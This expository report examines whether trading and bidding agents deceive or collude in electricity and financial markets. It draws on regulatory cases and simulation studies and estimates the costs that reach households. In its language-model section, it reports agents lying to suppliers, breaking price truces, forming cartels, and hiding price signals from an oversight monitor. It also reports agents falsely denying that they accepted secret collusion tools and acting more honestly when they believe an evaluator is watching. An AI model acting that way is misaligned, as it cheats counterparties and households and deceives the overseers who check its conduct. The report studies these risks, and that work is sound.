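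Each practice episode had 21 steps, and the agent had to finish it holding nothing. Its only inputs were the time, its holdings and the current price. After 500 episodes, it bought for 20 steps and sold everything in the last. In 1,000 test runs at each level of volatility, this strategy made a small but statistically significant average profit at the low and middle levels. At the middle level, the agent beat a method that was given the correct formula for price movements and estimated its parameters from ten times as much data.

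At the highest level, the profit was indistinguishable from luck. The researchers based this level on Microsoft's shares in April 2018 and called it realistic. The middle level was less than a fifth as high. Strategies calculated with full knowledge of the market made no significant profit at the highest level either, so better learning would not have solved the problem.

The agent also may not have discovered much. At each step, the reward formula credited it for buying at the current price, although a purchase costs money. Tsaknaki and colleagues attribute the steady buying to the form of this reward, and when they reversed the sign, the agent sold first instead. The final sale was compulsory, so the agent mainly had to learn how much to buy at each step.

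### What the designers built in

In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) wrote the manipulator's behavior into the reward more openly. They trained three types of trader on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. One type, the "manipulator," received the usual profit reward plus a bonus for every change in its position, and it gave little weight to later rewards. The bonus stands in for practices such as wash trading, in which a trader fakes activity by trading with itself. But this agent had no means of misleading anyone, because it could only buy, sell or hold, it trained alone, and prices did not react to its trades.

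The manipulator had the fewest episodes of heavy losses, but they lasted the longest. Because it was rewarded for trading often, its behaviour cannot show that manipulation emerges from profit-seeking alone. Aldridge and colleagues based the result on one training run per setting and on reading charts by eye, and they present it as a reason for further tests. A companion study, *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026), uses the same reward in a market where trades do move prices. The manipulator there can affect other traders, but the bonus still favours rapid trading from the start.

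| Study | What the researchers supplied | What the agent had to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Martínez-Miranda and colleagues | Spoofing as an available action | When spoofing pays |
| Shearer and Rauterberg | Outside holdings tied to the benchmark | How to trade so as to move it |
| Tsaknaki and colleagues | A reward for buying and a compulsory final sale | How much to buy at each step |
| Aldridge and colleagues | A bonus for changing position | When to change position |

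The benchmark experiment is the closest of these to ordinary business, because many firms hold contracts whose value depends on a market price.

### False and missing statements about a power station

In Britain, power stations send the grid operator Physical Notifications, their best estimates of what they will generate in each period. If supply looks short, the operator buys more power through the Balancing Mechanism, sometimes at very high prices.

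In an invented example, a 400 MW station has a running cost of £45 per MWh and could sell its output for one hour of the evening peak at £100 per MWh, for a profit of £22,000. Instead it tells the operator that it will be off. The operator expects a shortage and pays the station £500 per MWh to run, which raises its profit to £182,000. If the operator found enough power elsewhere, the station would earn nothing. The bluff is therefore more profitable on average than selling at £100 if the chance of an order to run is above 12%, and the operator has few alternatives on an evening when supply is short.

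InterGen, which owned four power stations in Britain, did something similar in 2016. Ofgem's *Final notice regarding the imposition of a financial penalty* (2020) reports that on 31 October and 7, 8 and 15 November, InterGen submitted Physical Notifications that misrepresented its best estimate of what its stations would generate. According to ACER's account, carried by Mondo Visione, staff deliberately and falsely claimed that some stations would not be running. InterGen also sent misleading "dynamic parameters", technical data about how a plant can operate. Supply was already tight, according to the trade publication New Power, and the false signals made the margin look even narrower. The operator then paid InterGen high prices to generate.

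CMS's *REMIT Update* reports that InterGen had to return about £12.8 million to the operator and pay a penalty of £24.5 million, which Ofgem had reduced by 30% from £35 million. If the £12.8 million was all profit, repayment plus a penalty of this size makes such a bluff unprofitable on average only when the chance of detection is above about one in three. Ofgem learned of InterGen's conduct from another market participant that had noticed suspicious activity.

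A station can also mislead the operator without meaning to. Ofgem's *Finding InterGen has breached Article 5* explains that British rules require stations to make reasonable efforts to keep the operator's data accurate. Ofgem's *EDF Energy (Thermal Generation) Limited agrees to pay £6 million* reports that an EDF company often overstated its plant's minimum output between September 2017 and March 2020, a breach Ofgem described as inadvertent. Suppose a station can run steadily at 200 MW but reports a minimum of 260 MW. An operator that needs the station to run has to buy the extra 60 MW, and may have to pay another plant to produce less. Ofgem reported that the companies behind the Carrington power station also admitted an inadvertent breach over misleading plant data.

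Software could easily produce the same error. A profit-seeking agent that sets the reported minimum would learn to report 260 whenever the extra sales were profitable.

Generators can also mislead the operator by not disclosing spare capacity. On 8 February 2017, South Australia ran short of power in a heatwave and some customers lost their supply, while half of the Pelican Point gas power station near Adelaide stood idle. The Australian Energy Regulator sued the company that runs the station, and the Federal Court found that the company had failed to disclose capacity it could have made available. An operator that knows about spare capacity a day ahead can arrange for it to start, but a large gas unit may take too long to help if the operator only learns about it during the shortage. A shortage also raises the price the owner receives for power from its other running plants, which gives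 it a reason to withhold this information, whether or not that was the motive at Pelican Point.

### How far financial results apply to electricity

Physical delivery limits some of these strategies. Unlike shares, which an investor can hold for years, electricity has to be used when it is delivered. A speculator who pushes up the price of this evening's power has only hours to find a buyer before having to take the power or settle the imbalance. The research on trend followers therefore applies better to electricity futures, which trade long before delivery, than to the day-ahead or intraday market.

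Metering does not prevent spoofing, because a cancelled order never leads to delivery. The results from financial markets should apply fairly directly to intraday electricity trading, where software already submits much of the volume. Spoofing cannot mislead other traders in a sealed auction, because they cannot see each other's bids. Australia's real-time auction falls between these two cases, because generators can keep rebidding and the operator publishes price forecasts based on the bids so far. A generator could offer cheap power early, so that a slow-starting rival stays off, and then move that power into a high price band when the rival can no longer react.

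Benchmark manipulation may be easier in electricity than in finance. Many power contracts use the day-ahead price as their reference, and when a power line is full, very few sellers may be able to set that price. A generator can also move the price by withholding supply, without buying anything at a loss. Whether it profits depends on the size and direction of its contracts. A generator that has sold most of its output in advance at a fixed price gains little from a higher day-ahead price, and can lose money if it has to buy power back.

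The poor results at high volatility are less reassuring for electricity than they seem, because an agent's ability to detect the effect of its own trades depends on how large that effect is relative to price swings. Power prices can swing far more than Microsoft's shares, which should make detection harder, but an agent's effect on them can also be large. In the earlier example, the price doubled when Firm A kept 20 of its 80 MW off the market, and an agent could detect an effect of that size despite a great deal of noise.

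Metering exposes some false statements, such as a wind farm's overstated output. It doesn't expose a false notification that a station will be off if the operator then pays the station to run, because the meter shows the station running as ordered. To prove the notification false, an investigator needs evidence of what the owner had planned to do without the order.

Withholding is harder to detect with batteries because their costs depend on future prices. *Strategic Arbitrage in Electricity Markets* (2026) points out that operators therefore lack the clear test for withholding that they have for conventional plants.

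The grid operator is also easier to exploit than a trader in one respect. A trader who suspects a false signal can stay out of the market, but the operator has to cover a possible shortage because ignoring a real one could cause power cuts. An agent that controls a station's notifications could therefore earn a high price for the same false statement again and again on evenings when supply is tight, and reinforcement learning needs repeated rewards like these.

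## Do language-model agents deceive when they trade and negotiate?

Language-model agents do deceive in simulations. In simulated businesses in 2026, leading models invented competing quotes, kept goods they had not paid for and broke price agreements they had just proposed. There is much less evidence from electricity markets. In a simulated household energy auction, language-model agents drove up the price without deceiving anyone.

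### What changes when a bidder can use language

Firm A's Q-learning agent needed about a week of experiments to learn that withholding was profitable. A language model has been trained on a great deal of writing about auctions, haggling and poker, so it can bluff in the first round. It can also bluff in words, for instance by falsely telling a buyer that somebody else has offered more.

Such an agent can write to its competitors too, and simply propose a price instead of leaving them to infer one from past bids.

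Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, use words such as "negotiating" and "colluding" to describe patterns of behaviour, without implying human-like understanding or intent. "Lying" can likewise describe statements that contradict information the agent has. But models also get facts wrong by accident, so KnownLieBench, a test from *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), first checks that a model can correctly say what a customer is owed. It then gives the model a business reason to deny the claim, without telling it to lie.

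### A price rise without a bluff

*Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) simulates a neighbourhood double auction with ten buyers and ten sellers, all run by OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. The auction ran for 100 rounds, each representing a day. Agents that failed to trade dealt with the grid, which charged buyers 20 cents per kilowatt-hour and paid sellers 10 cents. Each agent received a prompt with its role, both grid prices, its own prices and rewards from the last ten rounds, and instructions to choose the bid that would earn the most over future rounds. The agents could not send messages.

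The language-model agents traded successfully from the start, while simple trial-and-error learners took about 40 rounds to trade as much. The language-model agents' price climbed from about 14 cents to 18 and was still rising at the end. The simple learners' price settled at about 16.5, and Lotfi and colleagues put the equilibrium at 15. A rise from 14 to 18 cents cuts a buyer's saving compared with the grid from 6 cents to 2 and raises a seller's gain from 4 to 8.

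Lotfi and colleagues explain that the sellers asked slightly more after each successful round, and the buyers kept accepting because their alternative was to pay 20 cents. The sellers were exploiting the buyers' poor alternative, not bluffing. They had no private minimum price to misstate, because every prompt included the lowest price worth accepting, which was the grid's 10 cents.

The price rise isn't necessarily collusion either. Supply matched demand, so every seller could find a buyer and had no reason to undercut the others. Any price between 10 and 20 cents is therefore stable within a single round once everyone bids it, since a buyer who offers less loses the trade. The even split at 15 cents is only one possible equilibrium.

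The sellers' alternative was just as poor as the buyers', so the explanation also doesn't account for why the buyers didn't push the price down towards 10 in the same way. Perhaps gpt-5-mini is more aggressive as a seller than as a buyer, but that is hard to tell with only one model in the experiment.

In another test, both grid prices rose by 7 cents and no agent was allowed to retrain. The simple learners kept bidding prices that had worked before and often failed to trade, while the language-model agents adjusted at once. This matters for electricity because a common objection to experiments with learning agents is that real markets change too quickly for such agents.

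### When sellers can write to each other

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five buyers and five sellers traded a metal over 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. Each agent could trade one lot per round and was instructed to maximize its company's profit. In the basic version, GPT-4.1 ran the sellers, and each seller could send one message per round to all the others. The prompt did not suggest what to write.

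The researchers then added pressure, oversight or both. The pressure was a note from the chief executive saying that management was scoring the average price of each seller's trades and would "decommission" sellers without healthy margins. The oversight began with a warning that sellers caught colluding would lose their licences. Another model read their messages and, once it found clear collusion, limited all sellers to five characters per message.

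| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Rough number of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 80 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 45 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 | 60 |
| Messages and pressure | $96.26 | $378 | 25 |
| Messages, pressure and oversight | $96.16 | $450 | 30 |

The sales figures are estimates worked out from the average price and the profit, and the maximum possible was 150.

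When sellers could send messages, their written reasoning showed more coordination and their asking prices became more alike. The effect on the prices buyers paid is less certain because the confidence intervals with and without messages overlap. Pressure from the chief executive had a much clearer effect, and oversight barely reduced it. But the chief executive's note rewarded a high price rather than a high profit, so a seller that obeyed it would have held out for a higher price even if it had ignored the other sellers. Agrawal and colleagues also raise this possibility.

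Coordination left these sellers worse off because they asked too much and missed most of their sales. If each had sold one lot per round at the competitive price, they would have made $1,500 in total, more than twice what they earned in any of the five conditions.

The sellers came closest to deception when they were under oversight. After the five-character limit took effect, some sent single symbols, such as a downward arrow, that the others could read as advice on prices. One seller planned a message that would sound out the others "without signaling collusion or price fixing". These sellers were hiding information from the overseer, but not very successfully, because another model could still recognise what they were doing.

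*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that collusion was unreliable even without monitoring. Three sellers with a cost of 10 competed for ten rounds in a market where the lowest price won every sale, and they could send each other non-binding messages. Prices rose or stayed high in one of five runs with a basic prompt, in none of five when the prompt also advised sellers to value long-term returns, and in three of five when a patient, long-term persona was added to that advice. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

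### Knowing the other side's limit

Huang and colleagues also studied bargaining between one supplier and one purchaser. In one version, the supplier's cost was 40 and the purchaser could pay at most 120. Normally each side knew only its own figure. In other runs, the researchers gave the supplier private information about the purchaser. They first hinted that the purchaser was in a hurry, then confirmed that it was and that it had no other suppliers, and finally revealed its exact limit.

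A supplier that knew the limit captured up to 56% of the possible gain, for a price of about 85, compared with 80 under an even split. With a cost of 70 and a limit of 150, the share reached 68%, for a price of about 124, compared with 110 under an even split. These are the highest shares observed, so the typical advantage may have been smaller.

More information did not always help the supplier. The first hint slightly lowered its share in one version and raised it in the other. In the second version, a supplier that knew the purchaser was in a hurry and had no alternative, but did not know the purchaser's limit, almost never reached a deal. It may have asked for more than the purchaser could pay.

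A supplier in these experiments could profit just by keeping quiet about what it knew. A battery owner who knows that the grid operator has no other plant to call on behind a full power line is in much the same position.

In another of the team's experiments, two drones explored a map, but only one could see the value of each location, and it reported the values to its partner. It was told to maximise the team's total score first and its own second. It was not told to lie, but 72 of the 128 values it reported over eight runs were false. In one round it reported that a location worth 2 was worth 0 and that a location worth 1 was worth 2. Its partner chose the location worth 1, and it took the one worth 2. Some of the 72 false values were probably mistakes, since they include ones with no obvious benefit to the drone.

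### Offers of secret cooperation

An agent can also accept an unfair advantage that somebody else offers. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents in games, not markets, a secret way to work with one competitor against the rest. Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98% of the time, even when the offer said that the advantage was secret and unfair to others. The other two refused that offer but often accepted the same advantage when the offer described it neutrally. When the offer raised ethical concerns, most of the larger models refused every time, so acceptance depended heavily on the wording.

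In a bluffing card game played by four small models, members of a secret alliance protected each other's bluffs and roughly tripled their scores.

Zeng and Rudzicz then tested four newer models: GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic. All four accepted a neutrally described secret channel every time, as long as the prompt did not mention an observer. The researchers later asked agents that had accepted a secret tool whether they had done so, and 72 of the 456 answers were false denials. Nearly all of these came when the observer could not see the record of the agent's choice.

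Sonnet 5 denied accepting the secret tools every time in that situation, and Opus 5 never denied it. Sonnet 5 also often denied accepting tools that were fair and open to everyone, so its denials may be a general reaction to being questioned rather than an attempt to hide collusion. The two OpenAI models denied accepting tools only when the tools were secret, which looks more like concealment.

### Lies to suppliers and rivals

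The most detailed tests of recent models come from Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI systems behave when they run businesses. Its *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. In a competitive version, several models run machines at the same location.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reported that all three models deceived suppliers but none colluded. Each model ran a vending business alone six times, and then all three competed in four joint games. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented terms that a supplier had already agreed to. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments and had written this down as a policy.

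A test in July produced a clear case of a false promise to rivals. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting, describes how GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to sell drinks for no less than $2.15. All of them were paying $1.50 a bottle. Once they had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, and Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the new price, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded that Opus be penalized.

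The promise was not binding, but it worked because the others believed it and raised or held their prices. They would have reason to distrust the next offer.

Opus 5 broke agreements more often than Sol did. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Andon counted 11 broken truces by Opus, two by GPT and one by Kimi, a Chinese model. A model that agrees to more truces also has more chances to break one. Opus invented competing quotes when it haggled with suppliers. It recognised that fixing prices could violate American antitrust law, but later proposed similar arrangements. It also refunded its customers only $8.54 in total over six games.

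Inventing a quote is an ordinary bluff, and an electricity retailer's agent could do the same when negotiating a long-term contract with a wind farm.

Deception has varied between models, with no steady trend from older to newer ones. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price cartel, sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found no deception by Opus 4.8, although it still joined some cartels. Andon Labs' later *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 had falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor was "quoting lower", and had formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

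It is hard to judge from the scores whether lying was profitable. Opus 4.8 earned much less than its predecessors, but it was also deceived by dishonest suppliers, so its honesty was probably not the main reason. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 both deceived suppliers, but GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 and Opus 5.5 only $9,235.

### How much of this comes from the test?

The agents in these experiments are told to make a profit, some forcefully. According to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, the prompt for the competitive vending game included a threat to shut down the less profitable agents. Few firms would include such a threat, but almost any owner of a trading agent will tell it to make money.

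To test how much such instructions matter, Zeng and Rudzicz removed the request to maximise points. GPT-4.1's acceptance of secret strategic advice fell from 100% to 14%, but it still accepted a secret channel every time. Eight other models didn't change their answers. The request to maximise points therefore explains only some of the misconduct.

It is harder to rule out that the models were role-playing, treating a competition between vending machines as a game like poker, in which bluffing is allowed. The news aggregator TechFeed contrasts Andon's findings with Anthropic's tests, in which Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour of any recent Claude model. Both results can be right, because a model that is honest in standard tests may still lie when it haggles for money. Petersson, of Andon Labs, replied that nobody has established that models distinguish a simulation from real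 business as reliably as people distinguish a video game from life. Simulated and real trading could be especially hard for an agent to tell apart, because in both cases it receives prices as numbers in a prompt.

Some models recognise when they are being tested. The Chinese article *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 knew it was in the vending simulation and remembered details from the paper about it. It suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test. It ordered too little to get wholesale prices, bargained weakly and finished twelfth. Its suspicions were partly correct, because the simulation does include dishonest suppliers. However, its behaviour there is a poor guide to how it would run a real business.

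A model can also look better than it is when it knows it is being tested. Zeng and Rudzicz offered GPT-5.6 Sol secret advice that they described as unfair. The model accepted 68% of the time, but only 36% when the prompt said that an evaluator could see its decision. Sonnet 5 refused even neutral offers whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluator, even one that could not see its choice. Good behaviour in an obvious test is therefore weak evidence of honesty in a live market, where the agent might have no sign that anyone is checking.

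The studies are also narrow. Lotfi and colleagues used one model, and Agrawal and colleagues used two from early 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Andon Labs covers many more models but runs each only a few times, so its examples are better evidence of what a model can do than of how often it does it.

Across these experiments, lying looks more robust than collusion. The metal sellers lost money by coordinating, truces in the vending games collapsed, and the three models tested in September deceived suppliers without forming a cartel. An agent can lie to a supplier on its own, but a price agreement lasts only if every seller keeps to it.

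### Why similar agents compete in one market and not in another

Agents can also keep prices high without exchanging promises. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, October 2026) showed that this depends heavily on the information each agent receives. In its simulations, sellers offered identical products and all buyers chose the lowest price.

In one arrangement, each agent set a price every round after reading the full list of recent prices, including its competitor's. Two such agents kept prices high, and consumers received only 15% of the gains from trade. In another arrangement, each agent saw only a summary of its own results and revised its plan every 25 or 50 rounds. Prices fell close to cost, and consumers received 95% of the gains.

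The researchers changed one feature at a time in a related market, where the products differed slightly, to find the cause. Hiding the competitor's price roughly halved the rise in prices above the competitive level, and so did replacing the full history with a summary. Letting an agent assign probabilities to several prices instead of choosing one left prices near the monopoly level. Each result comes from five runs that sometimes varied widely, so the sizes of these effects are approximate.

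Hiding competitors' prices did not always stop agents from charging high ones. When only one of the two agents could see its competitor's price, the other learned from its own sales that it could still sell at high prices. The lowest price on offer averaged 0.26, compared with a competitive level of about 0.11 and a maximum of 0.36. The researchers ran this test and each of their other tests of mixed markets only once.

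The agents also wrote notes about their plans. When they were given full price histories, 94% of the notes mentioned ideas such as avoiding a price war or setting a high price for the competitor to follow, compared with 34% when they were given summaries. Bichler and colleagues treat the notes as behaviour that may not reveal how the model reached its price, and cite other research in which collusive results did not show in the models' stated reasoning. An agent's explanation of its bid can therefore raise suspicion of collusion but can't rule it out.

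High prices could arise quickly. One language-model agent faced a simple program that raised its price after every sale and lowered it whenever it failed to sell. The agent matched each increase, and both reached the maximum price in 21 rounds, which would take less than two hours in Australia's five-minute auction. The fastest of the newer learning agents described earlier needed about 50,000 rounds.

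A better-informed competitor could stop this. One learning program used the visible price to calculate what each alternative would have earned. It priced just below the language-model agent and took 71% of the profit over 300 rounds. The language-model agent gave up its high price after about 200 rounds.

None of these pricing agents needed to deceive anyone, since charging a high price that everyone can see involves no false claim. Agents in a sealed electricity auction would not see each other's bids, which should make it harder for them to settle on high prices together. They would still see the market price and their own sales, and in the mixed run an agent's own sales were enough for it to learn that high prices were profitable.

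## What does this cost the market and households?

A higher price costs buyers the same amount whether the seller lied, withheld power or followed a competitor's price. Some of the extra money becomes profit for sellers, including ones that did nothing wrong, and some pays for unnecessary fuel.

### Who gets the extra money

When Firm A offers 60 of its 80 MW in the four-plant hour, buyers pay €60 instead of €30 for each of their 110 MWh.

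| | A offers 80 MW | A offers 60 MW | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers pay | €3,300 | €6,600 | +€3,300 |
| Cost of running the plants | €2,500 | €3,000 | +€500 |
| Firm A's profit | €800 | €2,400 | +€1,600 |
| Profit of the €30 rival | €0 | €1,200 | +€1,200 |

The plants cost €500 more to run because A withholds 20 MWh that it could have produced for €20 each. The €30 rival supplies half of that instead, and the €60 rival supplies the other half. Economists call the €500 a deadweight loss because nobody gains it. The other €2,800 is a transfer from buyers to sellers.

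A gains less than half of what buyers lose. The €30 rival earns €1,200 while still offering at cost. If a court gave A's entire gain to the buyers, they would still be €1,700 worse off.

The example assumes that buyers need 110 MW at any price. Suppose instead that one buyer is a workshop that gets €50 of value from 1 MWh. It buys at €30 but shuts down at €60, losing a €20 gain that no seller receives.

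When a home is paid for false savings, its equipment determines how much of the payment is waste and how much is a transfer. The home that inflated its baseline with a heat pump spent £2.50 to gain £3, so most of the false payment was waste. The home with a battery wasted only 25p. In both cases, the operator also had to get the missing kilowatt-hour elsewhere.

### How the cost reaches a bill

How soon a household pays for a wholesale price rise depends on its tariff. A home that pays the hourly price and uses half a kilowatt-hour in A's hour immediately pays 1.5 cents more. A home on a fixed tariff pays nothing extra that day, because its supplier has usually bought most of the power in advance. But companies that sell power in advance base their prices on the auction prices they expect. If A withholds regularly, the next contracts cost more, and so does the next fixed tariff. With 100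 such hours a year, the home pays an extra €1.50. The household would probably never notice, but a million such homes would pay an extra €1.5 million in total.

The grid operator's payments reach customers by a different route. In Britain, NESO recovers the cost of balancing through a charge on each unit of electricity. Generators stopped paying this charge in April 2023, which roughly doubled the rate for everyone else. NESO now fixes the rate in advance, and it published the rates for April 2026 to March 2027 in December 2025. If a power station's false notice cost NESO £1 million in January 2027, that month's charge could not include it. NESO would recover the money through a later charge, partly from people who were not customers in January.

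Energy UK, a trade association, calculated that system costs made up £32 of a typical household bill in 2024, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Consumers pay £2 billion to balance Britain’s power grid*. A change in balancing costs doesn't always change bills by the same amount, because cheaper balancing may require more investment elsewhere in the system (NESO, *Balancing costs*).

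Lower levies can partly offset a rise in wholesale prices. Many British wind and solar farms have contracts that guarantee them a fixed price, and a levy on suppliers makes up the difference when the market price is lower. If withholding raises the market price, the levy falls and customers recover some of the increase, but only for the output that these contracts cover.

### How much money is involved

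Balancing the British grid cost £3.093 billion in the year to March 2026, according to NESO's *Incentives BP3 End-Scheme Report* (2026). The year before, it cost about £2.7 billion, including £1.7 billion due to limits on what the power lines can carry, according to pv magazine's *Grid balancing costs up 10% in Great Britain*.

These totals cover everything NESO paid to balance the grid, so they don't measure losses from manipulation. NESO would have had to spend much of that money even if every bid had been honest. March 2026 was the most expensive month, at £373 million. NESO attributes this largely to strong wind in Scotland, where transmission lines are congested, and to higher fuel prices after the closure of the Strait of Hormuz.

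NESO also calculates a benchmark for balancing costs from only wind output and the wholesale price, based on how these related to balancing costs over the previous three years. For 2025/26 the benchmark was £2,936 million, or 95% of the actual cost. The remaining £157 million doesn't measure manipulation either, because the benchmark leaves out other factors, such as which region the wind blows in. And if somebody had manipulated the market throughout those three years, the benchmark would already include the cost.

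The Demand Flexibility Service involves much less money. The figures for its first two winters come from NESO's *Demand Flexibility Service Post Consultation Update and Preparing for Go Live* (2026), and those for the third from NESO's *Nearly 2 million households and businesses registered for Demand Flexibility Service* (2025).

| Winter | NESO's spending | Measured reduction | Spending per MWh |
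|---|---|---|---|
| 2022/23 | £11.1 million | 3.3 GWh | about £3,400 |
| 2023/24 | £11.9 million | 3.7 GWh | about £3,200 |
| 2024/25 | £0.94 million | 3.9 GWh | about £240 |

The price fell when NESO stopped reserving the service for tight evenings and made it compete with other ways of balancing the grid. The lower price also made cheating less profitable. The invented home with a battery earned an extra £3 for 1 kWh of false savings, close to the average price in the first two winters. At the 2024/25 average of 24p, the extra earnings from a single event would not cover the 25p it cost to inflate the baseline. But one inflated baseline can serve several events, and NESO bought reductions 44 times that winter. NESO also accepted offers as high as £1.29 per kWh.

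NESO forecast that the service would save consumers £483,000 in balancing costs that winter. If that figure already subtracts what the companies were paid, the alternatives would have cost about £1.4 million. In that case, the saving would have disappeared if about a third of the measured reductions had not been real.

No available evidence links a measured household loss to a learning agent's deception. InterGen's false notices came from its staff, and the shared battery software in Australia could raise costs without learning or making false statements. The agents that profited from low voltage did so only on a simulated grid. A real loss of this kind would be hard to find because it would appear in small amounts on millions of bills, often months later.

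### Harm that does not appear on a bill

Deception also gives the operator a false picture of the grid. Suppose NESO buys 10 MW of savings, but half of them exist only because companies inflated their baselines. Demand falls by only 5 MW, and NESO has to find the other 5 MW at short notice. Measured against the inflated baselines, the companies still appear to have delivered all 10 MW, so NESO may rely on them again.

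It is safer when companies honestly deliver less than they offered, because the shortfall is visible in the records. In winter 2024/25, NESO accepted offers to reduce demand by 5,421 MWh and measured a reduction of 3,918 MWh, so it knows to expect less than companies offer.

False prices can also attract the wrong investment. Suppose an investor keeps seeing A's €60 price and builds a 5 MW plant that needs €40 per MWh to cover its running and construction costs. The plant makes a profit of €20 per MWh as long as A withholds capacity. If A goes back to offering all 80 MW, the price returns to €30 and the plant can't recover its costs. The market didn't need the plant, because 20 MW of cheaper capacity was standing idle when it was built.

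Honest companies may leave a market in which others cheat. NESO's Demand Flexibility Service pays each successful company the price it offered. Suppose real savings cost an honest company 30p per kWh. A competitor has the same costs but inflates its baselines, so that only half of its measured savings are real. Each measured kWh costs it 15p, so it can offer 20p and win. The honest company sells nothing and eventually leaves. NESO pays 20p per measured kWh, which works out at 40p per kWh actually saved, more than the honest company would have charged.

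Household flexibility also depends on trust, because it requires many people to let software control their cars, heating or batteries. The UK government wants 10 to 12 GW of flexible demand from homes and businesses by 2030, up from 1.6 GW in 2024. Some people take part for reasons other than money. Nesta, an innovation foundation, found that customers with prepayment meters joined the Demand Flexibility Service partly to learn about saving energy and partly because they enjoyed it, although the rewards were small compared with their annual bills. People with such motives might lose interest if they learned that others were being paid for savings they hadn't made.

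### When many agents react at once

Agents can raise costs without deceiving anyone. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) models households that choose when to run their appliances in a market where the price rises with total demand. In its simplest example, two homes want to run an appliance at the same time. If both do, each pays $500. If one waits, each pays $250 for electricity, but the home that waits also suffers $300 of inconvenience. Waiting would cut the combined cost from $1,000 to $800, but the home that waits would be $50 worse off, so neither does.

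In a larger simulation, six learning agents each tried to cut their own household's costs. Over 130 test days, their highest total cost was more than double the highest under the best central schedule. Comparing actual bills with the best possible schedule would therefore overstate the cost of deception, because self-interest can raise bills even when no agent deceives.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), from the Berlin research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, covers larger failures. The paper describes its method as exploratory, and its four smart-grid patterns are hypothetical scenarios.

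In the first scenario, which is about herding, an optimistic forecast of renewable output prompts a few trading agents to buy power. Others follow the rising price, the trade press reports the rise, and more agents buy until the bubble bursts. The first step is doubtful, because a forecast of plentiful wind normally lowers the price of power, so a competent agent would sell. Darius and colleagues cite evidence of herding in energy markets, but it concerns participants following each other during oil price swings and crises such as the Covid-19 pandemic.

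In the second scenario, competing firms use bidding agents, often from the same supplier, that learn to match each other's price increases. The Australian battery study gives some support to the concern about shared suppliers, though it found a different mechanism. The third scenario adds agents that bet against trends and manipulators that make small purchases to imitate the start of a trend. Prices then swing unpredictably between bubbles and crashes.

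In the last scenario, agents that help keep the grid stable develop their own signals, which people cannot read. A hostile agent learns the signals and sends false ones, coordination breaks down, and power cuts spread. Darius and colleagues show how serious such failures can be by citing the 2015 cyberattack that cut off about 225,000 households in Ukraine and Italy's 2003 blackout. Both events show that power grids can be vulnerable, but learning agents did not cause either one.

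### Which households lose

Households that can't shift their electricity use help pay for other homes' false savings but can't claim any themselves. Suppose 100 homes share a grid, and ten with batteries each collect £3 for a saving they did not make. The operator recovers the £30 by charging every home 30p. Each battery home gains £2.70, and each of the other 90 loses 30p.

*How fair is flexibility?* (Fell, 2019) discusses the ability to shift electricity use to other times as "flexibility capital". This ability depends on equipment, housing, who lives in the home, their daily routines and how confident they are with digital technology. A family with an electric car can let software move its charging to the middle of the night, but a family in a rented flat that has to cook for children at six has much less choice.

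Edgar, in *Household Energy Flexibility*, a September 2026 paper for the consumer organisation Which?, used an Ofgem survey to estimate how much of their electricity use households can shift. The most flexible households can shift about 10% on average, while a quarter of all households can shift only 0.1%. If a home from each group used 2,700 kWh a year and saved 15p for every kilowatt-hour shifted, the more flexible home would save about £40 a year and the other about 40p.

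Richer households own more of the equipment. RAP's *Flex-ability for all* makes the same point about Europe, where lower-income households could benefit most from lower bills but are rarely the first to get the technology. Edgar adds that the UK government's updated flexibility plan includes no measure of which types of household take part or how flexibility affects them. Without such a measure, the government could miss a transfer of money from poorer to richer homes.

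Some participation figures look more encouraging. Two thirds of the electric-car chargers in UK Power Networks' area are in the company's flexibility services, according to its *DSO Panel Report 2025/26* (2026), though the figure covers only people who have a charger. National Grid's *Flexibility Market Insights Report* (2026) counts more than 40,000 vulnerable households in the company's local market.

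Signing up doesn't necessarily bring in much money. NESO's payments under the Demand Flexibility Service in winter 2024/25 averaged 48p for each of the 1.98 million homes and businesses signed up. NESO paid the companies that organise the savings, and its announcement does not give the amount that reached households.

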